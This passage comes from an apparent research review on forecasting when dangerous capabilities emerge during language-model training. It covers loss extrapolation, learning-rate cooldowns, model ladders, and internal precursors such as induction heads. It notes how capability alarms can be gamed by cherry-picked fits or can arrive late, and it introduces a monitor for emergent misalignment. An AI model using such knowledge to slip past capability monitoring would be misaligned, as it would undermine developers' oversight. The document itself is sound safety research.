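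Their other refits are perhaps more worrying for a developer. Changing the fit's starting values, error measure or algorithm changed the results, sometimes a lot, and more than half of the surveyed papers give little or no description of their fitting. Someone who wanted to avoid an alarm could try several procedures and keep the reassuring one. A developer can guard against this by committing to a procedure before the run begins and testing it during the run, by fitting the first half of the checkpoints so far and measuring how well the fit predicts the second half.

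### From loss to answers and scores

There is some reason to expect answer likelihood to be about as regular as loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that, for a given training set-up, the loss on correct answers is a shifted power of the validation loss. Putting the single-run curve into their formula gives

$$L_{\text{test}}(D) \approx K\left(\frac{A}{N_0^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

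which also falls smoothly towards a floor. A narrow example comes from *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026), on models that learn to split a number into its two prime factors. The researchers plotted validation loss against training tokens for factors of 16 to 40 bits. On logarithmic axes the curves were close to straight lines, both for a model with 325 million parameters and for one with 2 billion.

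However, averages over many answers are smoother than single answers. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the loss on each token of a fixed validation set across checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. The paper attributes the smooth curve for the whole set to many separate steps, as the model learns different tokens at different times. A dangerous-capability test with a hundred short answers may have only a few hundred tokens to score, so a few such steps could bend its curve noticeably. A developer tracking one crucial answer might see no trend before the step.

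The experiments in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* are close to the developer's problem. The researchers fed the model worked solutions from stronger models and measured, at each token, how well its predictions matched the solution. They used ten measures, such as the log-probability of the solution's token and whether that token was among the model's five most likely, and averaged each in eight ways. This gave 80 candidates, including plain answer likelihood. For each test, they chose the candidate that extrapolated best within the early checkpoints, then fitted the curve $f(t) = a - b\,t^{-c}$, where $t$ is the amount of training.

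On the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, they fitted these curves to checkpoints up to step 350,000 and extrapolated to about four times as much training. They did this for six hard tests, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The average error was 3 per cent of the range the chosen measure had covered during training.

They then predicted accuracy instead, on ten easier multiple-choice tests. They related the chosen measure to accuracy on checkpoints up to step 80,000 and used that relationship to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, against 5.9 when they used general validation loss and 5.5 when they used the amount of training. However, the chosen measure gave the best prediction on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, its prediction was off by 6.9 points, while the one based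 on the amount of training was almost exactly right.

The description of the experiment suggests that the prediction used the measure's actual value at step 1.4 million. If so, nobody could have made that prediction at step 80,000. A developer at that point would have to extrapolate the measure and then convert it into accuracy, and the errors from both would add up. The paper also says that it does not extrapolate accuracy on the hard reasoning tests. A test of hazardous capability would probably resemble those more than the easy ones, and the evidence on the hard tests covers only the likelihood-type measure, in one model.

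### Forecasting from the score's own past

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict test scores for the rest of a run from its first fifth. The network's inputs were the scores so far and the probabilities that the run's latest checkpoint gave to 256,000 tokens of web text. One version used only the past scores. The researchers also tried LC-PFN, an existing general-purpose program for extrapolating learning curves.

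The comparison method was a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that converts average validation loss into a score. It used the true future loss rather than a forecast of it, which gave it a big advantage. This method amounts to the view that equal loss means equal ability. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Test | Logistic curve, true future loss | LC-PFN, past scores | Network, past scores only | Network, past scores and token probabilities |
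|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.7 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| PIQA | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| WinoGrande | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The network given only past scores beat the logistic curve, which was given the future loss, on nine of the ten tests. This is probably the best evidence that a run's history contains predictive information that its loss does not. The evidence isn't purely within-run, though, because the network had learned the shape of score curves from 144 other training runs. LC-PFN had not learned from any language-model runs and still beat the logistic curve on seven tests. The full network also gives a range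 with each forecast. Its 80 per cent ranges contained the true score 77.6 per cent of the time, so a developer could base an alarm on the upper end of the range instead of the central estimate.

These averages don't separate out the runs in which a score stayed at chance for the first fifth of training and then rose sharply. In such a run, the early scores are just noise around the guessing rate, so the forecast would have to come from the token probabilities or from what the network learned from other runs.

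*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found less benefit from a separate token term. It used checkpoints trained with less computing power to forecast how often the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model solves problems that require a written-out answer. The forecasts became reliable once the checkpoint with the most training compute had used about 1/300 to 1/100 of the target model's computing power. A formula with separate terms for model size and training tokens did not predict the final model's performance significantly better than one based on total computing power.

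### Pass rates during reinforcement learning

Researchers have also extrapolated pass rates along single runs of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a pretrained model practises on problems and gets a reward for correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve, which with slightly changed symbols is

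$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}$$

$R$ is the pass rate after computing effort $C$, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing effort at which the model has made half the total gain, and $b$ sets the steepness. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, fitted the curve up to 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and extrapolated to 100,000. The pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems followed the extrapolated curve closely. Like Choshen and colleagues, they got steadier fits by ignoring the start of the run, in their case about the first 1,500 GPU-hours.

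A good fit doesn't settle which curve is right. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fitted the observed scores well. Only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling, so the two must give different predictions far enough ahead.

The larger obstacle for early warning is that these curves are useful only once the pass rate has begun to rise. If every checkpoint scores zero, any sufficiently late $C_{\text{mid}}$ fits equally well, so the fit can't be used to distinguish a model that will pass next week from one that never will.

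*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a way round this. The researchers took two checkpoints of one reinforcement-learning run, at steps $t_0$ and $t_1$, and extrapolated in a straight line the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities for the next token:

$$\mathbf{l}_{t'} = \mathbf{l}_{t_0} + \frac{t' - t_0}{t_1 - t_0}\,(\mathbf{l}_{t_1} - \mathbf{l}_{t_0})$$

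The result is a projection of the model at a later step $t'$, and it can write answers. A developer could therefore give the projected model a dangerous-capability test before the real one exists, even if the current model's pass rate is zero. The researchers tried this only on mathematics and programming tests, on which the models already had some success. On four of these tests, the projected model averaged 46.7 per cent and the model from real training averaged 44.8 per cent. The researchers count this as an improvement in performance, but the projected model overestimated the real run's score on all four tests.

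## The view that separately trained, finished models predict better

Checkpoints from the middle of a run are unfinished models because their learning rate has not yet decayed, so extrapolating from them means using unfinished models to predict a finished one. The alternative is to train several smaller models, let each complete its own learning-rate decay, and extrapolate from them to the large one. This extrapolation has to account for model size, which is constant within a single run, but every data point comes from a finished model, which is what the developer wants to know about.

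### Why decay lowers the loss

Each training step uses only a small sample of the text, called a batch, so the algorithm gets a noisy estimate of which change to the weights would lower the loss.

We can think of the loss as height in a landscape and the weights as a position in it. The landscape is a long valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downwards. At a high learning rate, the weights move quickly along the valley but keep bouncing from side to side, so they stay some way above the floor. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off between speed and oscillation. When the learning rate falls, the bounces get smaller and the weights settle, so the loss drops even if the model has read little more text.

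A toy model with a single weight gives the size of the effect. Let the loss above the floor be $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the bottom and $h$ the steepness, and let each estimate of the slope contain a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. After many steps at a constant learning rate $\eta$, the average loss above the floor is

$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2(2-\eta h)} \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}$$

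when $\eta h$ is small. Halving the learning rate halves this excess. It also halves the speed along the valley, so it makes sense to keep the rate high for most of the run and lower it towards the end.

Some evidence suggests that real networks behave like this. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) measured the loss at points on the straight line between the weights before and after a learning-rate decay. The loss fell smoothly all the way, which suggests that the weights had settled deeper into one valley rather than crossing into another.

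How much of the effect remains depends on the learning rate schedule. On a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak learning rate, the rate 60 per cent of the way through is still about 41 per cent of the peak.

### Hoffmann against Kaplan

This problem became well known through a dispute over how to divide computing power between model size and training tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

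Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to unfinished models. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, a cosine decay lasting 130 billion tokens. Their figure for a model trained on far fewer tokens came from partway through such a run, when the learning rate had hardly fallen. A schedule of the right length would have produced a lower loss, so the mid-run figures made short training look worse than it was. This made the best number of tokens for small compute budgets seem higher than it was, so that number seemed to grow more slowly as budgets increased. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the error contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text.

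They also measured the harm directly, by giving models schedules up to five times longer than the training they would get. The models did clearly worse once the schedule was more than 25 per cent too long. A checkpoint 60 per cent of the way through a run likewise has a schedule 67 per cent longer than the training it has received.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained with about the same amount of compute. That is strong evidence for their advice, but it doesn't show that the learning rate explains Kaplan's different answer.

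Incomplete learning-rate decay probably explains little of the difference between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and corrected its set-up one part at a time, using over 900 training runs of models with up to 901 million parameters. They estimated the exponent $a$ in the rule that the best model size grows as $C^a$, where $C$ is computing power. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.88 before adjusting for batch size, and Hoffmann and colleagues about 0.50. On one of two training sets, the reproduction gave 0.84. Counting the computation in the network's last layer lowered this to 0.71, shortening the initial period of rising learning rate lowered it to 0.60, and giving every run its own complete decay lowered it only to 0.57. The researchers reached 0.50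 by tuning the batch size and optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate and no decay. The decay explanation still appears in later work, for example in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Raw checkpoints are still unsafe for early warning, because an alarm depends on the loss itself. By contrast, a developer choosing a model size only needs to know which model has the lowest loss for a given amount of computing power, and an error that raises every model's loss by a similar amount leaves the order unchanged. Porian and colleagues found that decay lowered the loss substantially, and by more as computing power grew. A developer who measured this reduction on small models and subtracted it from a large run's loss would therefore probably correct by too little.

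### How late the alarm comes

Take again the invented run with a loss of $1.80 + 0.40 \times (D/100\ \text{billion})^{-0.301}$ after $D$ tokens. Suppose now that this curve gives the loss of finished models, each with its decay timed to end at $D$ tokens, and that the checkpoints of a run with a constant learning rate read 0.05 higher. The ability in question appears at a loss of 2.10. A model finished at 260 billion tokens would reach it. The tracked loss reaches 2.10 only when the curve for finished models is at 2.05, so

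$$D = 100\ \text{billion} \times \left(\frac{0.40}{0.25}\right)^{1/0.301} \approx 477\ \text{billion}$$

The alarm comes 217 billion tokens late, which is almost ten days in a run of 1 trillion tokens lasting 45 days. Meanwhile, a checkpoint at 300 billion tokens looks safe, although anyone with a copy of its weights could push it past the threshold with a short learning-rate decay.

The problem is worse when the threshold is nearer the end of the run. If the ability appears at a loss of 2.02, a model finished at 729 billion tokens would have it, but at a constant learning rate the tracked loss would not reach 2.02 until about 1.7 trillion tokens. The developer would get no warning until the loss suddenly drops during the final learning-rate decay, when the run is almost over.

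The gap is constant here only for simplicity. Under a cosine schedule it shrinks as the learning rate falls, so the loss late in the run drops faster than it would from the extra tokens alone. A curve fitted to the middle of the run can therefore predict a final loss that is too high. Hägele and colleagues point out that extrapolating past the end of a cosine schedule can instead predict a loss that is too low, because part of the late improvement came from the decay and the learning rate is by then too small for much further progress.

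Choshen and colleagues found that uncorrected checkpoints improve loss forecasts. This is compatible with all of the above, since a forecast can have a small average error and still tend to overestimate the loss.

### A ladder of small finished models

The closest thing to a full test of this view also uses answer likelihood. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted the test scores of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models from a "ladder" of 16 small models. They trained four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, for four lengths each, from 20 to 200 tokens of text per parameter. Every small model used the same data mixture as the large ones and had a learning-rate decay matched to the length of its own run. Training the whole ladder took about 1 per cent of the computing power used for the two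 large models.

The forecast has two steps. The first predicts the task loss $L_{\text{task}}$, which is the bits per byte on the correct answers, from the numbers of parameters and tokens. It uses the same formula that researchers fit to pretraining loss, with separate constants for each test. The second converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{Acc}(L_{\text{task}}) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L_{\text{task}} - L_0)}} + b$$

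For the first step, the researchers used only the average of the last five checkpoints from each small run. For the second, they used about 1,400 checkpoints from throughout training, because finished and unfinished models tended to fall on the same curve. This considerably narrows the problem with unfinished models. A high learning rate seems to delay when a model reaches a given answer likelihood, but not to change the accuracy at that likelihood much.

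The average error was 3.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion one. The next table gives the error on each test, in points, using task loss and using loss on general web text instead.

| Test | 7B, task loss | 7B, general loss | 13B, task loss | 13B, general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
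| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

On the two ARC tests, the ladder overestimated task loss and so underestimated accuracy by 8 to 11 points. Predictions from finished models can therefore also give a warning too late. The error here comes from extrapolating from small models to large ones, and completing the learning-rate decay does not prevent it.

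General loss did better on average, mainly because it avoided these two misses. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss as the default, because general loss may poorly predict performance on tasks unlike the web text it is measured on. A test of hazardous skills could easily be such a task, but their study used only ordinary benchmarks.

They suggest that variation between neighbouring checkpoints can show in advance which tests will be hard to predict. Across ten tests, the variation in task loss near the end of a small run correlated at 0.82 with the error in the second step. But the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.33 when one test, WinoGrande, is excluded, so low variation is weak evidence that a test will be easy to predict.

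The 7-billion-parameter model illustrates the problem with unfinished models. Its developers had planned a cosine decay over 5 trillion tokens but stopped at 3.9 trillion, when the learning rate was about a fifth of its peak. Before comparing the model with the forecast, Bhagia and colleagues trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the rate to a tenth of the peak. Without this step, they would have tested a forecast for finished models on an unfinished one.

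The ladder failed on a version of the same tests in which the prompt lists the options and the model has to pick a letter. In the version above, the researchers compare the likelihoods of the possible answers, each presented as a continuation of the question. The small models often score at chance on the letter version, so their results can't be used to fit the second step. Bhagia and colleagues turned to the large runs' own checkpoints instead. Within each run, accuracy on the letter version started to climb rapidly at nearly the same time on every test, at around step 70,000 in the 7-billion-parameter run and around step 20,000 in the 13-billion-parameter run.

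They fitted the second step to checkpoints from after the climb, up to about half of the 7-billion run and a quarter of the 13-billion run. They combined this fit with the ladder's forecast of task loss and predicted the final MMLU scores to within 0.3 and 0.4 points. This impressive result drew on both kinds of trend. However, they didn't predict the climb itself, because the fit needed checkpoints that already had the ability. The two models also needed separate curves, so the same answer likelihood could correspond to different accuracy even though both models trained on the same mixture.

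A developer with a dangerous-capability test that all small models fail would be in a similar position. A ladder might forecast the likelihood that the finished model will assign to the correct answers, but the developer would not know how high that likelihood must be for the model to pass.

### Finishing a copy of the run

A developer can also remove most of the learning-rate bias while still measuring a trend within one run. Hägele and colleagues studied a schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase, the cooldown. With this schedule, the developer can copy any checkpoint, run the cooldown on the copy and test the result, while the main run continues at the high rate. The copies are finished models that share the main model's size, seed and earlier training data, so the developer can measure the trend across several of them.

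The copies seem to be as good as models trained separately for the same length. Hägele and colleagues trained models of 33 to 360 million parameters for three lengths each, with a separate cosine run for every length. They then repeated the experiment with one constant-rate run per size and three cooldowns from its checkpoints. The losses matched almost perfectly, and the second method used about half the computing power. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, used the same method in over 280 experiments. They reused the checkpoints of shorter runs in longer ones and lowered the learning rate over the last 20 per cent of tokens, because they expected checkpoints from cosine runs to bias their fit. The typical error was about 0.004 on the 30 runs with the lowest loss, which they had left out of the fit. That would be negligible next to the invented gap of 0.05.

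For a single large run, the cooldowns require extra training. Suppose the developer of a 1-trillion-token run wants finished copies at 200, 400, 600 and 800 billion tokens. If cooldown makes up the last 20 per cent of each copy's training, the four cooldowns use 400 billion extra tokens, or 40 per cent of the main run. Hägele and colleagues found that a 5 per cent cooldown nearly matched a cosine schedule in a run of about 20 billion tokens. With 5 per cent cooldowns, the four copies would add 10 per cent. The developer also has to wait for each cooldown to finish, and must either use spare machines or interrupt the main run.

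Checkpoint averaging needs no extra training, only storage for another copy of the weights. The developer averages the weights over a window of recent steps and tests the averaged model. If the weights keep bouncing between the sides of the valley, their average lies nearer the middle, and so nearer the floor. Hägele and colleagues averaged within windows of 500 steps and found that windows of up to 2,500 steps worked best. Averaging improved the loss considerably, but not as much as a proper cooldown did. If averaging removed 0.03 of the 0.05 gap in the invented run, the alarm would come at 327 billion tokens instead of 477 billion, which is still late.

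There is little direct evidence that either method works for answer likelihood. The evidence for averaging is about loss. The evidence for cooldowns also includes test scores from a 1-billion-parameter model that Hägele and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens. It averaged 46.2 per cent across eight benchmarks with a 20 per cent cooldown and 46.3 per cent with a cosine schedule. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, but only in a short run in which they compared losses.

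### Calculating the effect of a decay

Luo and colleagues propose a formula that would let a developer estimate the effect of a cooldown without carrying it out. Their multi-power law gives the loss at step $t$ after the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises:

$$L(t) = L_0 + A\left(S_W + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\eta_\tau\right)^{-\alpha} - B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1} - \eta_k)\,G_k(t)$$

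Here $\eta_\tau$ is the learning rate at step $\tau$, and $S_W$ is the sum of the learning rates during the warm-up. The first two terms form a power law much like the one for a single run, but the sum of all learning rates so far replaces the number of tokens. In the valley picture, that sum represents the distance travelled along the floor.

The last term is the benefit of decay. Each reduction in the learning rate, $\eta_{k-1} - \eta_k$, lowers the loss in proportion to its size. The factor $G_k(t)$ spreads this benefit over time, because the weights need some steps to settle:

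$$G_k(t) = 1 - \left(1 + C\,\eta_k^{-\gamma}\sum_{\tau=k}^{t}\eta_\tau\right)^{-\beta}$$

It is small just after the reduction and approaches 1 as training continues. Once it is close to 1 for most of the reductions, the total benefit is roughly $B(\eta_0 - \eta_t)$. The toy model gives the same proportionality to the learning rate.

Luo and colleagues fitted the seven constants to at most three runs with different schedules, then accurately predicted the loss curves of schedules they had left out of the fit. They also used the formula to design a schedule that reached a lower final loss than a cosine schedule on a 400-million-parameter model.

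The constants are hard to get for a single large run. Until the learning rate changes, every difference $\eta_{k-1} - \eta_k$ is zero and the last term vanishes, so the run provides no information about $B$, $C$, $\beta$ or $\gamma$. The formula also has no term for model size. The developer would have to assume that constants from smaller models still apply, or cool down a copy of the large model at least once. That cooldown would directly show what a finished model can do at one point in the run, and the formula could then help estimate this for other points.

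The law forecasts only pretraining loss. A developer could try to convert that forecast into answer likelihood using the relation Mayilvahanan and colleagues found between the two, but the result would combine the errors of both formulas.

### Changes of data mixture late in a run

Developers often change the training text when they lower the learning rate. Hägele and colleagues describe this as a form of fine-tuning, and note that the developers of Llama 3 used it to judge the quality of different data. For early warning, changing the text adds a second source of sudden improvement at the end of the run.

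Lowering the learning rate can raise test scores even when the data stay the same, as they did in Hägele and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter run. Scores on MMLU and HellaSwag turned upwards at about 80 billion tokens, when the cooldown began, though OpenBookQA did not benefit as clearly. A lower loss did not always bring better scores. Letting a cosine schedule fall all the way to zero improved the loss, but the average score was 45.9 per cent, against 46.3 for a schedule that stopped at a tenth of the peak. These results are weak evidence of how large the jump might be in a capable model, since the 1-billion-parameter model finished with only about 30 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25.

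The corrections for the learning rate don't cover a change in the training text. Bhagia and colleagues compared their ladder with the OLMo 2 models before the last stage of base training, so they did not test whether it predicts the models after that stage. The multi-power law's only input is the learning rate, so if the developer has switched to a mixture rich in code, for instance, the formula can't account for the effect on a test of hacking skills.

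If the developer has already chosen the final data mixture, a copy can train on it during its cooldown, while the learning rate falls. Cooling down a second copy on the ordinary text would show how much of any improvement comes from the data. If the final mixture contains material close to the dangerous task, the copy trained on it is the one to track, because a trend through checkpoints or copies that have seen only ordinary text could miss most of the rise in answer likelihood.

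## The view that likelihood detects a new ability but does not warn of it

Cooling down or averaging a checkpoint gives a developer a better reading of answer likelihood, but answer likelihood can't serve as a warning if it hardly moves until the ability arrives. Du and colleagues found that on MMLU the probability of the correct option began to rise only when accuracy did, so an alarm based on that probability would have gone off just as the test score became informative.

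People who hold this view look for a warning inside the network instead. A sudden ability may depend on a component that must form first, and a developer who knows what to look for could find that component before the model's outputs show any sign of the ability. The best evidence comes from copying, a harmless skill that language models learn early in training through a mechanism researchers understand unusually well.

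### How a network learns to copy

If a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and the word "Dr" comes up again a page later, "Okafor" is a good guess for the next word. Researchers call this kind of pattern completion "induction". A model that has learned it can also continue a repeated string of random tokens.

Induction takes two attention heads, one after the other. An attention head lets the network fetch information from earlier tokens while it processes the current one. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes the circuit.

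In the first layer, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "Okafor" also carries the information "preceded by Dr". In the second layer, an induction head at the second "Dr" uses that record to find "Okafor" and raises its probability. The induction head has no record to use until the previous-token head works, so a network with a single layer can't do induction.

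*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues of how this circuit forms during training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, induction heads formed and the models abruptly got better at using earlier text, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that the network no longer had to learn the previous-token step. One-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it sooner. This is good evidence that having to learn the previous-token step had delayed the deeper models.

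### Thirty runs that differ only in seed

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether the previous-token head gives usable warning. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their seeds, on an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and stretches of text repeat at varying distances. Howe also trained 15 networks in which any alarm would be false, because they could not learn induction. Ten were trained on a version of the language without repeats, and five had only one layer.

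Howe measured copying by how much more probable the model finds a token when it can copy that token from earlier in the text, expressed in nats (units of natural logarithm). Howe counted the ability as present once this advantage reached 2 nats (about 7.4 times as probable) in two consecutive evaluations. The alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10.

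In the 30 ordinary runs, copying emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came first every time, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the training up to that point. The ability emerged earlier in runs with earlier alarms, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

For comparison, Howe tried an alarm based on training loss, with a threshold chosen in hindsight. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and at worst it came 25 steps after the event. A rule that only detects an event as it happens will still rank the runs almost perfectly. Howe had planned to compare the alarms by rank correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake.

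Copying also rose slightly before its jump, but the timing of this early rise was almost uncorrelated with the timing of the jump (a correlation of −0.03). This result is the most direct evidence for the view because the copying advantage is Howe's closest measure to answer likelihood. Both depend on the log-probability of a known correct token.

However, Howe defines emergence by the same copying advantage, so the experiment tests whether an early rise in likelihood predicts a later jump in likelihood. It doesn't test whether likelihood can give early warning that a model will pass a pass-fail test, which may happen after the jump. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models can have strong induction heads and still have low accuracy on a copying task.

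None of the 15 blocked runs set off the alarm. Howe had expected the ten runs without repeats to set it off, but their previous-token scores never rose above 0.061. In this language the current token is enough to predict the next one, so a previous-token head is useful only if the text repeats.

### Three blind tests

Howe calibrated a forecast on 15 of the ordinary runs and checked it on the other 15. The forecast window was 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15. Before training any new models, Howe published a fixed rule that the ability will appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm.

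The first blind test used wider networks and a language with fewer repeats, and the rule was right in all ten runs. The second used a new artificial language, and the rule was right in nine of ten runs. The rule gave no false alarms in either test, though each test had only three blocked runs.

Howe next looked for what determines the gap between alarm and event, and found settings that would break the rule. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a much steadier fraction of the time to emergence, with a median of 84.3 per cent and a range of 74 to 90 per cent. This gives a proportional rule:

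$$t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

Howe found this pattern after the fact, so it needed a separate test. Under the new rule, the event had to come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and it did in all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

This third test was easier to pass than the first two. After an alarm at step 5,500, the original rule gives a window of 300 steps, and the proportional rule gives 1,375. The test also covered only five runs, and a rule that works 80 per cent of the time would succeed in all five about a third of the time. Still, the actual ratios were between 1.16 and 1.23, closer to the predicted 1.19 than the rule required.

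Howe has no tested explanation for the 84 per cent figure, and the figure may differ for other abilities or architectures. A developer would have to measure it on many small runs before relying on it.

### A language that fools the precursor

The absence of false alarms depended on the language, so Howe designed another in which the next token depends partly on the token before the current one. This makes a previous-token head useful even without repeats. In ten runs that could not learn induction, the previous-token alarm gave a false alarm every time, between steps 650 and 4,400.

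Howe fixed the alarm by requiring both a previous-token signal and a partial rise in copying at the same evaluation. The table compares the alarms. Howe calls the second language the trap language.

| Language | Signal | Rank correlation with emergence | Median lead, steps | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 | 0 of 15 |
| First | Training loss, best threshold | 0.977 | 50 | not given |
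| First | Early rise in copying | −0.03 | not given | not given |
| Trap | Previous-token head | not given | not given | 10 of 10 |
| Trap | Previous-token head and rise in copying | 1.000 | 1,900 | 0 of 10 |
| Trap | Early rise in the induction head's own score | 0.988 | 550 | 0 of 10 |

Copying alone was also an unreliable signal, because it set off brief, premature alarms in two of the ten ordinary runs in the trap language.

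The repair casts doubt on the view that likelihood gives no warning. In the trap language, the previous-token head forms for reasons unrelated to copying, probably well before copying begins, so the rise in copying would usually be the second condition met and would set the time of the alarm. If so, a likelihood measure carried nearly all the timing information in this language, though it carried none in the first. This is a guess, because Howe reports the timing only for the combined alarm, but the correlation of −0.03 can't be taken as a general rule.

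### The same order in larger models

Howe also examined five published Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. At step 512, after 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was already 0.37, but the copying advantage was only 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint, step 1,000, the advantage was 9.7 nats, which makes the right token about 16,000 times as probable. Pythia has no checkpoints between these two, so copying may have risen gradually over the intervening billion tokens.

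All five models made the jump at about the same token count, as one would expect from *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, which uses the batch size, the context length and statistics of the training text to predict when induction heads form. For these Pythia models, a forecast from the training settings alone could therefore have done as well as one from the network's internals. Howe's result from the 30 small runs is stronger evidence for forecasting from internals, because those runs differed only in their seed.

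The precursor also came first in two generations of OLMo. In the older one, the previous-token head had formed by 8 billion tokens. The copying advantage was then 0.71 nats, below the threshold, which the model passed by 12 billion tokens. The right token was already about twice as probable, so a developer tracking likelihood would also have seen an early sign of copying. In the newer one, the head had formed by 1 billion tokens, when copying was absent. The next checkpoint Howe tested, at 21 billion tokens, had the ability, so the lead could have been up to 20 billion tokens.

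Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, studied a more general internal signal in three models (Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE) that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. The signal measures roughly how many independent directions an attention head's output varies in. In each of the ten induction heads that Xu followed, it rose one or two checkpoints before the head began doing induction. In one Pythia head, the signal had risen tenfold by 0.54 billion tokens, and the head was doing induction by 6.3 billion. Xu sampled no checkpoints between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens, so the lead could be anywhere from about half a billion to 6 billion tokens.

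This signal is less specific than Howe's because it also rises in heads that end up attending mainly to the first token of the text. A developer who saw it rise would know that some head was specialising, but not what for. The signal gave no advance warning of previous-token heads.

Xu also found that OLMo had three induction heads at 23 billion tokens but didn't reach 30 previous-token heads until 117 billion. This doesn't contradict Howe, whose alarm needs only one strong head, but an alarm based on the number of heads could have come far too late. The heads that do the copying also change during training. Of all the heads in either the first group to pass Xu's test for induction or the final group, only about a third were in both, and OLMoE's two strongest early heads later lost the pattern almost completely. A monitor should therefore search every head at each checkpoint instead of following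 a fixed list.

### A fine-tuning monitor with no lead time

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a change in behaviour rather than a new ability, but it is closer to a safety problem than copying is. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built an internal monitor for it and measured the monitor's lead time.

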